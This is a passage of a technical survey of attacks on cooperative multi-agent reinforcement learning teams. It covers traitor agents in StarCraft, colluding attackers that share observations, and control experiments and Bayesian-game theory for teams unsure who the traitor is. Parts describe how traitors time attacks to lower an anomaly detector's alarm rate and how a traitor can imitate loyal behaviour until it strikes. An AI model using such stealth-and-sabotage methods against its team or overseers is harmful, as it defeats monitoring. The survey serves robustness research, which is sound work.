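In a two-step battle with $\gamma = 0.9$ and potentials of 1, 3 and finally 0, the first bonus is $0.9 \times 3 - 1 = 1.7$ and the second is $0.9 \times 0 - 3 = -3$. After discounting the second, the total is $1.7 - 2.7 = -1$, which is minus the starting potential. If the traitor had left the victims alone and the middle potential had stayed at 1, the bonuses would have been $-0.1$ and $-1$, and the discounted total would still have been $-1$. Rearranging the victims therefore doesn't change the traitor's total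 bonus, but it does give the traitor 1.7 immediately after the shove, while the plain reward provides no such prompt feedback.

The final potential must be zero. If the final arrangement kept a potential of 2, the second bonus would be $-1.2$ and the total would be $1.7 - 1.08 = 0.62$, so the traitor would gain from leaving the victims scattered when the battle ends. Forbes and colleagues credit this correction to a 2017 paper by Grzes.

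The same cancellation applies from any state $s$ onwards. If $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in that state, then

$$Q_{\text{shaped}}(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s).$$

The bonus lowers the value of every available action by the same amount, so the optimal traitor policy doesn't change.

The algorithm doesn't quite match the proof, however. The terms cancel only if a state's potential is the same when the battle enters that state and when it leaves, but the published pseudocode updates the predictor between those two points. If the update lowers the middle potential in the example from 3 to 2.9, the total is $1.7 - 0.9 \times 2.9 = -0.91$ instead of $-1$. Each difference is small, but it probably tends to favour novel states, which is the bias the technique is supposed to remove.

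The proof used by Chen and colleagues requires the predictor's score to depend only on state and time, but the predictor's weights also depend on everything the traitors did earlier. Forbes and colleagues prove a broader version that covers random network distillation. The learning algorithm itself may also affect whether the guarantee holds. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) examines when such guarantees still hold with replay buffers (stores of past experience reused for learning) and learned value estimates, and considers it unresolved how the speed of changes in the bonus relates to the stability of learning. CuDA2's replay buffer holds bonuses that older versions of the predictor calculated.

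### What an unchanged optimum implies

If the proof holds, any extra damage from CuDA2 comes from better search. The bonus doesn't change how much harm the worst-case traitor can do to a given team, so it can only help training find a traitor closer to that worst case. When CuDA2 does more damage than the plain negative reward, the damage measured with the plain reward was an underestimate of the team's existing vulnerability.

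Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares two learners that keep a table of estimated values. One receives the bonuses, while the other instead has the potential $\Phi(s)$ added to its initial estimates. Wiewiora proves that, given the same experiences, both make identical updates and then choose actions with the same probabilities. The bonus therefore has the same effect as changing the initial estimates. Forbes and colleagues point out that this equivalence does not hold for potentials that change over time, so for CuDA2 it is only an analogy.

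An agent's initial estimates can greatly affect how long it takes to learn. Wiewiora cites earlier results on tasks where an agent has to find a goal. The time needed may grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if the initial estimates are too low, but grows only polynomially if they are optimistic and the environment is deterministic. A good potential doesn't guarantee fast learning, however. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examined a grid world where the potential was the true optimal value of each state, and found that the benefit still depended on the initial estimates.

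Chance can affect the result more when several traitors learn at once. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) proves that potential-based bonuses preserve a game's Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies in which no player can do better by changing only its own. But a game can have several equilibria, some much worse for the victims than others, and a bonus may lead the traitors to any of them. *SAT-MARL* (2020) accordingly warns that reward shaping in multi-agent systems can improve or worsen performance.

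### Battles with one, two or three extra marines

Chen and colleagues added one, two or three traitor marines to each of two battles, six marines against six and eight against eight. Without traitors, the frozen team won close to 100% of the six-against-six battles.

They compared CuDA2 with three baselines, and ran every experiment five times:

- traitors that stand still;
- traitors that act at random;
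- traitors trained on the plain negative reward, with no bonus.

The first two control for the mere presence of extra units. The third tests the bonus, since it differs from CuDA2 only in the bonus. QMIX and VDN ran for about 2 million steps and MAPPO for about 20 million. Only the battles with six marines and one traitor used all three algorithms, and the remaining experiments used QMIX.

In the replays, two CuDA2 traitors collided with the victims at the start of the battle and then moved back and forth at the edge of the victims' view. Chen and colleagues believe that the collisions break up the formation, so the enemy can kill the marines one at a time, and that the back-and-forth movement affects the victims' decisions. Since distant and dead teammates look the same in SMAC, a traitor that keeps crossing the edge of a victim's view would seem to die and come back to life every few steps.

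A SMAC unit's input normally has a slot for each ally, so an extra marine makes the input longer. Chen and colleagues don't explain how policies trained in a team of six handle the extra slots. If the victims' networks ignored those slots, the victims couldn't see the traitors, and the traitors could do harm only through collisions.

CuDA2 lowered the win rate more than the baselines did under all three algorithms. Its advantage was fairly weak with one traitor and clearer with two or three. Adding more traitors also did more damage. Because the attacker added traitors without hijacking any loyal marines, these results are better evidence about interference than experiments that hijack more and more of a team.

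With two or three traitors, the six-marine team suffered more than the eight-marine team. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the ratio of traitors to loyal units, since two traitors are a third of six marines but a quarter of eight. With a single traitor, the smaller team did not suffer more, even though its ratio was still higher.

It is hard to say how large any of these effects were. The results appear mainly as training curves, without a table of final win rates. The second measure, allied deaths, includes the traitors' own deaths, so an attack looks milder if a traitor hides and survives. Neither measure is the reward the traitors were trained on. A traitor that saves the last enemy from a nearly victorious team turns a win into a loss but hardly changes the total damage, so a lower win rate doesn't necessarily mean that CuDA2 came closer to the optimum covered by the proof.

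Another test, with two traitors among eight marines, used the raw novelty score instead of changes in it. The raw-score traitors stayed near the middle of the map, and the victims moved around less. The CuDA2 traitors disrupted the victims in the centre and then survived by leaving the combat area. Chen and colleagues say that CuDA2 also reduced the win rate more effectively, but they support this comparison only with heat maps of the units' positions. They left detecting the traitors and defending against them to future work.

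### Traitors that share what they see

Chen and colleagues' traitors could learn to work together during training but could not exchange information during a battle. In *CAMA*, Niu, Fan and colleagues (2026) let traitors do so. The traitors are again hijacked team members, two to four per team, so each additional traitor leaves the team with one fewer loyal agent. The loyal agents follow a frozen MAPPO policy.

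The work compares three modes of collusion:

- **Collective.** All traitors pool their observations at every step. A Transformer, a type of neural network that learns which inputs are relevant to each other, combines them into a shared summary. Each traitor uses this together with its own observation, and they all attack at every step.
- **Disguised.** The traitors still pool their observations, but they attack only at selected moments and otherwise follow the normal policy. A small network predicts for each traitor how much the attack's estimated value will change between steps. If the average prediction is above a threshold, they all attack.
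- **Spied.** Each traitor compares its own prediction with the threshold. Those above it attack, while the others act normally and pass on what they see.

All three modes need a private channel between the traitors during the battle, which is more access than a lone traitor requires.

Niu and colleagues support this ranking with three theorems. They score an attack as $\alpha D + \beta S - \gamma C$, where $D$ is the return the team loses, $S$ measures stealth, $C$ is the cost of attacking, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are weights. The first theorem is that traitors who share observations can do at least as much damage as independent ones, because they can always ignore the extra information. This applies to the best possible policies, but not necessarily to the ones that training finds.

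The other two theorems are about skipping attacks that aren't worth it. The net benefit of attacking at step $t$ is

$$b_t = \alpha g_t - \beta k\,\delta_t - \gamma c_t,$$

where $g_t$ is the return lost, $\delta_t$ the added exposure, $c_t$ the cost and $k$ the minimum rate at which stealth falls with exposure. Leaving out the steps where $b_t$ is negative improves the total score, and deciding separately for each traitor improves it further. But this treats the damage at each step as a separate item that can be added up, which Niu and colleagues describe as a first-order approximation. In a battle, an early collision changes what a later one can achieve. The trained traitors don't calculate $b_t$ anyway. They use the predicted change in value and a fixed threshold of −0.30 or −0.40, depending on the map. Since the thresholds are negative, the traitors attack even when they expect the value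 to drop a little.

### How much collusion adds

Niu and colleagues tested the three modes on four StarCraft maps against five existing attacks, including AMI. They extended each existing attack to several traitors that act only on their own observations. The table gives the traitors' average reward over five random seeds, and each row includes the best of the five independent attacks.

| Map | Traitors | Best independent attack | Collective | Disguised | Spied |
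|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1c3s6z vs 1c3s5z | 2 | 16.39 | 17.31 | 17.11 | 16.96 |
| | 3 | 18.28 | 18.70 | 18.51 | 18.29 |
| | 4 | 18.24 | 19.41 | 18.93 | 18.57 |
| 8m | 2 | 13.29 | 13.68 | 13.44 | 13.38 |
| | 3 | 15.49 | 15.58 | 15.34 | 13.95 |
| | 4 | 16.86 | 17.07 | 16.79 | 16.37 |
| MMM | 2 | 15.51 | 15.66 | 15.27 | 15.16 |
| | 3 | 17.75 | 18.01 | 17.10 | 17.01 |
| | 4 | 19.14 | 19.16 | 18.91 | 18.62 |
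| 1c3s5z | 2 | 16.02 | 17.05 | 16.87 | 16.68 |
| | 3 | 17.43 | 18.17 | 17.31 | 17.12 |
| | 4 | 18.59 | 18.87 | 18.47 | 17.43 |

The collective attack scored highest in all 12 rows, so sharing observations seems to help, but it beat the best independent attack by only 0.1% to 6.4%. Going from two to four independent traitors raised the best score by 11% to 27%, depending on the map. The number of traitors therefore mattered much more than whether they colluded, although part of that increase comes from the team having two fewer loyal units.

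The effect of a few percent more reward on the team is also unclear, because Niu and colleagues don't report win rates. Up to four of the eight marines on the 8m map worked for the attacker, so the team may well have been losing every battle even without collusion, in which case collusion only made the defeats heavier. For comparison, Tao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *GroupGuard* that collusion among language-model agents raised attack success by up to 15% over individual attacks.

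Niu and colleagues also suggest that traitors who don't coordinate can interfere with each other. Their evidence is that AMI's reward on the first map fell from 18.28 with three traitors to 17.64 with four. This was the only such drop among the five independent attacks on any map. The AMI runs with four traitors varied far more than those with three, so one or two bad runs could explain much of the drop.

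Another test on the first map is more convincing. Traitors that shared a simple average of their observations did better than AMI traitors that shared nothing, and those that used the Transformer did best.

### Whether the disguise works

Niu and colleagues measured stealth with an existing detector that flags unusual actions. They divided the number of alarms raised against all the traitors by the length of the battle. Of the three modes, the spied attack had the lowest alarm rate in every setting and the collective attack had the highest. On the 8m map with three traitors, the rates were 0.96 for the spied attack, 1.00 for the disguised attack and 1.45 for the least conspicuous of the independent attacks.

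That example is among the most favourable. The spied attack had a lower alarm rate than every independent attack in eight of the 12 settings, while the disguised attack did so only in that example. Even the spied traitors weren't very well hidden, since each set off roughly 0.3 to 0.7 alarms per step. It's hard to tell how suspicious that would look to an operator without the rate of false alarms against loyal agents.

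The alarm rate also doesn't account for how long the battles lasted. On the MMM map with two traitors, the average battle lasted about 55 steps under the collective attack and 127 under the spied attack. Multiplying these lengths by the alarm rates of 1.64 and 1.31 gives roughly 91 alarms per battle for the collective attack and 166 for the spied attack. The spied attack also set off more alarms in total with three or four traitors. An operator who steps in after a certain number of alarms would therefore eventually have more evidence against the stealthier traitors, although it would build up more slowly.

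The timing of the attacks did matter. On two maps, Niu and colleagues compared the disguised attack with one that struck about as often but at random moments. Both were about equally exposed, but the disguised attack earned more reward. The spied attack likewise did better than a version that picked its attackers at random. Raising the threshold made the traitors attack less often, and their exposure and reward also fell.

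## Control experiments: does a traitor mislead its teammates or only stop helping?

When a team with a hijacked member starts losing, its win rate alone doesn't show how much of the loss comes from the traitor misleading its teammates and how much from the traitor no longer helping. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* raises this objection to Li and colleagues' AMI attack. The researchers add that in their own experiments, making a single member act at random "could severely increase the failure rate", but they give no figure. In Lin and colleagues' experiment with a randomly acting Stalker, the win rate was just 3.4%.

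Watching replays doesn't establish whether a traitor misleads its teammates or only stops helping. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, hijacked one member of StarCraft teams trained with QMIX and MAPPO. The traitor could use only its own observations. The teams won 97% to 100% of their battles without a traitor. With one, three of the four teams lost all 32 test battles, and the fourth won two.

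The traitor hid behind the team while the others attacked as normal, then walked forward and died after they had all been killed. Guo and colleagues believe that its behaviour affected its teammates' decisions and led to their defeat. But the traitor also wasn't shooting while it hid, and teammates who attack as normal don't look obviously misled.

### Splitting the loss in two

To separate the two effects, an experimenter needs a third condition, in which the member does nothing. Write $J_{\text{full}}$ for the average return of the fully loyal team, $J_{\text{idle}}$ for its return with one member idle, and $J_{\text{traitor}}$ for its return when that member is a traitor. Then

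$$J_{\text{full}} - J_{\text{traitor}} = \underbrace{(J_{\text{full}} - J_{\text{idle}})}_{\text{withdrawal loss}} + \underbrace{(J_{\text{idle}} - J_{\text{traitor}})}_{\text{interference loss}}.$$

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose the loyal team earns 20, the team with an idle member earns 14, and the team with a traitor earns 10. The withdrawal loss is 6 and the interference loss is 4, so 60% of the damage would have happened even if the traitor had been idle.

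Win rates can make the same battles look very different. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the team wins 98% of games at full strength, 3% with the idle member and none with the traitor. Interference then seems to account for only 3 of the 98 points lost, because the team already loses nearly every battle with one member idle and the traitor has almost no wins left to take away. Experimenters can avoid this problem by reporting returns, or by choosing battles that the team can still win with a member missing.

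The interference loss is negative if the trained traitor does less harm than an idle member would. That would be a sign of poor training, since a worst-case traitor would do nothing if that were the most harmful option.

### Idle, random and absent members

An idle member can still affect its team. A marine that stands still takes up space, may draw enemy fire and remains visible to nearby teammates. A member that acts at random is a worse control, because it sometimes shoots an enemy and sometimes bumps into a teammate. If it hinders the team more than it helps, using it as the baseline counts accidental interference as loss of help.

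Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021) encountered this difference in *Collective eXplainable AI* while estimating how much each agent contributes to its team. They replaced missing agents with ones that did nothing, acted at random, or took the actions of another trained agent. One of their test games was Harvest, in which agents pick apples and a tree stops producing if they pick it bare.

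Estimates made with idle substitutes differed from those made with borrowed actions by an average of 73.1 reward units, a large gap for a team that earned about 450 in total, or 90 for each of its five productive members. Estimates made with random and borrowed actions differed by only 20.5. Heuillet and colleagues attribute the larger gap to the damage that moving substitutes do, such as stripping trees, and conclude that idle substitutes give the most faithful estimates.

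Those estimates are Shapley values, which average an agent's contribution over many possible subsets of the team:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big).$$

$N$ is the team of $n$ agents, and $v(S)$ is the reward when only the members of $S$ play their trained policies. Withdrawal loss uses only the term where $S$ contains everyone except agent $i$. The gap of 73.1 also includes games with several substitutes, so it could be smaller when only one agent is replaced.

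How much an agent helps its team is a poor guide to how much harm it could do. In Harvest, the sixth agent wandered around without picking apples, and when Heuillet and colleagues removed it from the map, the team still earned about 450. Hijacking that agent would deprive the team of almost no help, but the hijacker could still use it to strip the trees.

Another control is to remove a member altogether. Guo and colleagues make a rough comparison of this kind. On a standard SMAC map, ten trained marines beat eleven enemies almost every time. When the researchers ran their own eleven-against-eleven battles, a team of ten loyal marines and a traitor won at most 6.25% of games. They take this as strong proof that the policies are vulnerable.

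The control experiment does show that ten marines are enough to win. But those ten had trained as a team of ten, while the ten loyal marines in the traitor experiment had trained as part of a team of eleven. The loyal marines may have learned tactics that fail without the eleventh marine's help, regardless of what it does instead. A better control would take the team trained as eleven and remove one marine at the start. To the others, the missing marine would look the same as a teammate too far away to see.

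When a traitor is added to a complete team, the corresponding control is an extra member that stands still, as in Chen and colleagues' experiments. This control may not capture the full effect of adding an unfamiliar unit, since a moving unit may disrupt the team more than a stationary one.

| Control | What the extra or missing member still does | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Idle member | Takes up space, may draw fire, stays visible | Counts accidental blocking as withdrawal |
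| Random member | Helps and obstructs by accident | Usually harder to interpret than an idle one |
| Absent member | Nothing | The team may never have trained one short |
| Idle extra member | Takes up space beside a complete team | The team never trained with an extra unit |
| Random outsider | Moves around without belonging to the team | Can get in the way by accident |

### Attackers from outside the team

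*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* tests interference by attackers that never belonged to the team. These are neutral third parties, such as spare marines on a battlefield or other cars on a road, that share the victims' environment but don't fight them or take part in their task. The victims keep all their members, so none of their losses come from a teammate withdrawing its help.

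The StarCraft victims first trained with neutral units that moved at random, so they were already familiar with outsiders. The researchers then froze the victims' policies and used QMIX to train some of the neutral units as attackers. The attackers didn't know the victims' rewards, so the researchers built a reward from two ways a task can fail: the victims take damage, or they run out of time.

A neutral unit with a limited view can't calculate that reward at every step. The researchers therefore trained a neural network $M$ to estimate it from the attackers' observations $o_t$. They only gave the network the result of each episode, a large reward if the victims failed and zero if they succeeded, and trained it to minimise

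$$L = \Big(R_{\text{final}} - \sum_t M(o_t)\Big)^2.$$

The network learns to divide the final result among the steps that led to it, so the attackers get some feedback before the episode ends.

They tested the attack in four StarCraft battles and two driving simulations:

| Scenario | Victims | Success without attack | Success under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1m | One marine | 100% | 4% |
| 1c_vs_30zg | One Colossus | 100% | 10% |
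| 8m | Eight marines | 95% | 8% |
| MMM | Ten units of three types | 96% | 0% |
| Highway | Three cars | 100% | 12% |
| Intersection | One car | 72% | 28% |

(The paper's introduction gives slightly smaller falls for the driving tasks, of 80% and 40%.)

These drops are large, even though the teams kept all their members. In three of the scenarios the victim was alone, so there was also no cooperation to disrupt. The results weaken the idea that traitors succeed only by depriving a team of a worker, an objection the same researchers raised against AMI. But they don't show how much of AMI's damage comes from losing a worker and how much from misleading teammates, because the setups differ. Both driving scenarios, for example, used three attackers, while AMI hijacks one agent.

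The researchers don't specify whether the neutral units moved at random, stood still or were absent in the games without an attack. Random movement would best match the victims' training. If the units were absent, some of the drop under attack could come from the extra obstacles on the field.

How much interference an experiment finds also depends on how well the attacker trains. On the 8m map, the new reward reduced the victims' win rate by about 80%, compared with 20% for a reward taken from earlier work on two-player games. An experiment that used only the older reward there would have underestimated the harm outsiders can do. On the highway, the figures were 90% and 25%. On a harder StarCraft map, both rewards reduced the win rate by about 90%.

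Measuring the loss from withdrawal only requires switching a team member off, but measuring the loss from interference requires finding a good saboteur. If the attacker is weak, the experiment underestimates interference, and withdrawal appears to cause a larger share of the damage than it would under the worst-case traitor.

The researchers also retrained one team against three fixed outside attackers. Its win rate under attack rose from 0% to 80%, but its win rate without an attack fell from 95% to 35%. (They call the map MMM in the text but 6h_vs_8z in the table.) The retrained team won more often when the attackers were present, so its success had come to depend on what they did. It could have learned to react to them, or only to take routes that work when certain paths are blocked.

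### Obstruction and misled decisions

Interference loss still combines two kinds of harm. A traitor can physically block its teammates by standing in a doorway, or it can mislead them by behaving in a way that makes them turn back from an open door. The neutral-agent results don't separate the two, since a car that blocks a lane can delay other cars however sensibly they drive.

The problem is worse in Multi-Agent MuJoCo, where the agents are joints of a single body and one bad push disturbs them all. It is also unclear what an "idle" joint should do, since a limp joint and a locked one would affect the body differently. A large interference loss in these tasks is therefore weak evidence that the traitor misled its teammates' decisions. Li and colleagues' gathering robots are more informative, because the traitor has not physically pushed a robot that drives across an empty arena to join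 it.

A method from research on cause and effect offers a more direct test. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, define how much of an action's effect passes through the responses of other agents. Adapted to a traitor, their method compares three runs:

1. The traitor attacks, and the experimenter records what its teammates do.
2. The same member stays idle, and its teammates respond normally.
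3. The member stays idle, but the experimenter forces its teammates to repeat their actions from the first run.

The third run keeps the teammates' altered decisions and removes the traitor's own actions. The drop in return from the second run to the third measures the harm that passed through those decisions. In the invented example, the team earned 14 with the idle member and 10 with the traitor. If the third run earned 11, then 3 of the 4 points of interference came through the teammates' decisions and 1 came directly from the traitor's actions.

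Triantafyllou and colleagues define the effect for a change in one action and the probability of an outcome, so applying it to a traitor's whole policy extends their definition. One of their test cases simulates an AI system that suggests sepsis treatments and a clinician who can override them. A different suggestion might help because the treatment is better, or because it prompts the clinician to step in.

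They also explain why it isn't enough to change the AI's first suggestion and hold all its later ones fixed. The clinician's choices may depend on how the AI would respond to them, and fixing the AI's behaviour removes that dependence. The same problem arises with a traitor that keeps adjusting its position as its teammates react, so the first run has to let everyone respond freely before the third replays the result.

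All three runs must have the same chance events, or a stray shot could account for the difference between them. In a simulator, experimenters can do this by reusing the same random numbers, then repeat the test over many episodes. With real patients, the same comparison requires assumptions about how chance events would have turned out.

The paired simulator runs that Fang and colleagues use to train their BLAST backdoor already do part of this control experiment. They show that the traitor changes its teammates' moves, but a third run is needed to tell whether those changes hurt the team.

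The test can't distinguish a teammate that was misled from one that responded sensibly to the traitor. If a traitor blocks a bridge, a marine may sensibly take the long way round. The third run repeats that detour even though the bridge is clear, so the test counts the delay as harm through the marine's decision, although the marine wasn't misled. Replaying actions can also fail outright if an enemy the marine shot in the first run is now out of range.

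Changing what the teammates observe would help separate the effect of the traitor's visible behaviour from that of physical obstruction. Gleave and colleagues did something similar when they hid the opponent's position from their simulated runner. For a StarCraft team, an experimenter could show the loyal units an idle teammate while the real traitor moves and bumps into them. Any remaining interference would then come mostly from obstruction. Alternatively, the loyal units could see the traitor but pass through it, which would leave only the effect of its visible behaviour. Neither version is possible when the agents are joints of the same robot, because the joints are physically connected.

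### Finding where coordination fails

If a traitor misleads its teammates, they should make incompatible choices. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) looks for such failures in teams with no traitor. It defines a coordination failure as one caused by incompatible actions, even though each agent does what it estimates to be best, rather than by one agent's inability to act well.

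Their method compares the agents' expectations. Each agent has a network that estimates the return from each available action, and $Q_i^{\max}$ is its estimate for the best one. Since all the agents share a reward, these estimates should roughly agree. If one agent expects 100 and another expects 20, at least one of them is badly wrong. The total disagreement in state $s$ is

$$D(s) = \sum_{i<j} \big|Q_i^{\max}(s) - Q_j^{\max}(s)\big|.$$

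Gross and colleagues flag starting positions where this exceeds a threshold, set so that about 10% qualify. They count an episode as a failure if its reward is roughly in the lowest 5% for randomly chosen starts. In a game where one agent tells another where to go, 10.9% of the flagged starts failed when the agents shared a network. In a game where three such agents had to cover three landmarks, 3.4% of the flagged starts failed, a lower rate than for random starts.

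Gross and colleagues acknowledge that a low reward doesn't prove that coordination was the problem. To check, they measured how often agents collided in a two-agent version of the landmark game. When each agent had trained its own network, collisions occurred in 47.6% of failures and 21.7% of other episodes. With a shared network, the figures were 22.1% and 15.9%. Low-reward episodes therefore show more visible coordination trouble than other episodes, but they also include failures with other causes.

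Traitor experiments could track disagreement among the loyal agents during play and compare runs with an idle member to runs with a traitor. Gross and colleagues' results suggest that this might work for some teams. With separate networks in the landmark game, disagreement crossed the threshold at some point in 81.8% of failures and 37.6% of other episodes. With a shared network, it did so in 26.2% of failures and 25.2% of other episodes, so it did not help distinguish them.

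This would be difficult to apply to most of the StarCraft attacks. MAPPO's central critic doesn't provide a separate estimate for each agent's actions. VDN and QMIX do have a value for each agent, but these values are trained to combine into an estimate of the team's return, so a large difference between two agents' values doesn't necessarily reflect different predictions of the battle's outcome.

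## Theory: what can be proved when nobody knows who the traitor is

In most of the experiments so far, the loyal agents behaved as if they could trust every teammate. When agents know their team may contain a traitor, they have to choose between relying on each other, which lets one traitor make the whole team fail, and working alone, which loses the benefits of cooperation even when everyone is loyal.

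*Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) models this dilemma as a Bayesian game, in which players use probabilities to reason about what they don't know about each other. Several of the researchers also designed the AMI attack.

### Hidden types and beliefs

The model extends the Dec-POMDP. At the start of an episode, each agent $i$ gets a hidden type $\theta^i$, which is 0 if it is loyal and 1 if it is a traitor. All the agents then act simultaneously, as usual. A loyal agent's chosen action $a^i$ goes ahead, but if the agent is a traitor, the attacker's action $\hat a^i$ replaces it. The executed action is therefore

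$$\bar a^i = (1-\theta^i)\,a^i + \theta^i\,\hat a^i.$$

The reward and the next state depend on the executed actions. The attacker knows everyone's type, but the loyal agents don't.

Li and colleagues assume that the team has at most one traitor, and that it stays the same for the whole episode. In a team of eight, the limit of one traitor reduces the possible combinations of types from 256 to 9.

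A loyal agent starts with a prior $p(\theta)$, the probability it gives each combination before the episode begins. It then updates this belief from its history $H$ with Bayes' rule:

$$p(\theta \mid H) = \frac{p(\theta)\,p(H \mid \theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} p(\theta')\,p(H \mid \theta')}.$$

If the agent's observations would be more likely with teammate 3 as the traitor than with everyone loyal, its suspicion of teammate 3 goes up.

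### Ex ante and ex interim robustness

Let $V_\theta(s)$ be the team's expected return from state $s$ when the types are $\theta$. An ex ante robust policy satisfies

$$\pi^{\text{EA}}(\cdot \mid H) \in \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p(\theta)}\Big[\min_{\hat\pi} V_\theta(s)\Big].$$

For each combination of types, the attacker picks the policy $\hat\pi$ that hurts the team most. The team then chooses the policy $\pi$ with the best average result, weighting the combinations by their prior probabilities.

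An ex interim robust policy solves the same problem with the current belief as the weights:

$$\pi^{\text{EI}}(\cdot \mid H, b) \in \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p(\theta \mid H)}\Big[\min_{\hat\pi} V_\theta(s)\Big],$$

where $b$ is the agents' beliefs. As the evidence accumulates, the agent can cooperate more closely with teammates it has come to trust and guard against the one it suspects.

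Li and colleagues interpret earlier robust training methods as ex ante, because those methods prepare a team for traitors in general without estimating who the traitor is. Some of these methods treat every agent as an adversary, which can make a team too cautious, since an attacker is unlikely to control every agent.

### An example with one suspicious move

Suppose an agent must decide whether to rely on a teammate. Relying on the teammate earns a reward of 10 if it is loyal and 0 if it is a traitor, while working alone always earns 4. The prior probability that the teammate is a traitor is 0.25. With no further information, relying on it earns $0.75 \times 10 = 7.5$ on average, which is more than 4, so the agent should do so.

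Before deciding, the agent sees the teammate make one move. A loyal teammate makes an odd move with probability 0.1 and a traitor does so with probability 0.8. After an odd move, the agent's belief that its teammate is a traitor becomes

$$\frac{0.25 \times 0.8}{0.25 \times 0.8 + 0.75 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.2}{0.275} \approx 0.73.$$

Relying would now give an expected reward of only about 2.7, so the agent should work alone for a reward of 4. After a normal move, the belief drops to about 0.07 and relying gives about 9.3. Odd moves occur 27.5% of the time, so the average reward is $0.275 \times 4 + 0.725 \times 9.31 \approx 7.85$.

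| Rule | Loyal teammate | Traitor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always work alone | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Always rely | 10 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Rely unless the move was odd | 9.4 | 3.2 | 7.85 |
| Rely only if the teammate is known to be loyal | 10 | 4 | 8.5 |

The gain of 0.35 is modest because one move is weak evidence, and the agent sometimes shuns a loyal teammate. If it could watch several independent moves before deciding, its average would rise to about 8.1 with two, 8.27 with three and 8.40 with five, approaching the 8.5 it could earn if it knew the teammate's type.

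The ex interim agent earns more because it uses the evidence. The names "ex ante" and "ex interim" may suggest that it earns more because it decides later, but an agent that planned everything in advance could also earn 7.85 by adopting the rule "rely unless the move was odd". The ex ante agent in Li and colleagues' definition can't do this, because it still gives a traitor a weight of 0.25 after seeing the odd move.

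### What the theorems guarantee

Li and colleagues first use the frozen-team reduction described earlier to prove that every fixed team has a worst-case traitor.

They then prove that both kinds of robust equilibrium exist if there are finitely many agents, states, observations and actions, the policies are stationary (they don't change with time), and the set of types is compact (closed and bounded, if the types are numbers). The proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. Each agent's best responses to the others form a convex set, and these sets vary smoothly enough that there must be some combination of policies in which each is a best response to the others.

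The equilibrium may require agents to choose some actions at random. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the equilibrium is unique or easy to find.

Suppose there are finitely many types and each has a prior probability above zero. Then, in the limit as time $t \to \infty$, the ex interim policy weakly dominates the ex ante one against a worst-case attacker, meaning it does at least as well whatever the true types are. The argument is that the agents' beliefs converge to the truth, and a policy that is optimal for the true types can't do worse than one designed for a mixture.

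The table shows why weak dominance holds only in the limit. An agent that knows its teammate's type scores the same as the "always rely" rule with a loyal teammate (10 each) and higher with a traitor (4 against 0), so it weakly dominates that rule. After one observation, the agent has a higher average than "always rely" but scores lower with a loyal teammate (9.4 against 10), so it doesn't dominate.

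Beliefs converge to the truth only if different types keep producing different observations. The proof also needs this condition, but the theorem doesn't state it. Without it, a traitor that behaves exactly like a loyal agent can't be identified by observation.

Li and colleagues describe traitors that attack intermittently, and attackers that control several agents, as straightforward extensions of their work. The definitions may extend easily, but a traitor that attacks only occasionally gives the team less evidence, and if types could change during an episode, the team's beliefs might never settle.

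To apply Bayes' rule, an agent has to know how its teammates would act under each type, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that agents can't access their teammates' policies after deployment. Their training algorithm, EIR-MAPPO, therefore uses a neural network to approximate the belief.

The paper proves that its learning rule converges with probability 1, but under strong assumptions. The attacker must learn much faster than the team, every combination of state, action and type must come up infinitely often, and the learning must have a stable equilibrium to settle into. The paper leaves guarantees for a finite amount of data as an open problem.

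### A traitor that waits

Suppose the traitor in the example copies a loyal agent until the decisive moment, so that it also makes odd moves with probability 0.1. If the agent accounts for this copying, an odd move does not change its belief, which stays at 0.25, and its average reward returns to 7.5.

An agent that hasn't adjusted still works alone after an odd move and earns an average of $0.1 \times 4 + 0.9 \times 7.5 = 7.15$, less than if it had ignored the evidence. If the traitor never makes odd moves, every teammate the agent refuses to work with is loyal, and the average drops to 7.05.

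How much protection remains depends on how many times the agent decides. Suppose it faces the same choice 20 times in an episode and can always tell afterwards if it was betrayed. The traitor does the most damage by betraying it the first time. The agent then earns 0 once and works alone the other 19 times, for a total of 76, which is almost as good as the 80 it would earn by never trusting anyone. With a loyal teammate, it would earn 200. But if there is only one decision, the agent earns 0 and has no later choice in which to use what it learned.

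The theory is therefore hardest to apply to short episodes, such as StarCraft battles, which may well depend on a single early clash. The limit result covers the value of play from some late time onwards, but not what the team lost before then. Discounting makes this worse, because with a discount factor of 0.99, a reward at step 500 counts for less than 1% of the same reward at the start.

Waiting does have a downside for the traitor, which has to help the team until it strikes. The best time to strike depends on how much the team can lose at once, and the convergence of beliefs doesn't limit that loss.

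### Why the order of moves matters

Li and colleagues assume that the traitor acts at the same time as everyone else. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks*, examine what changes if the traitor sees the team's plan first. They illustrate the difference with a small matching game, which we can picture as a courier choosing between two doors. The traitor can block one door. The team earns 1 if the courier gets through and 0 otherwise.

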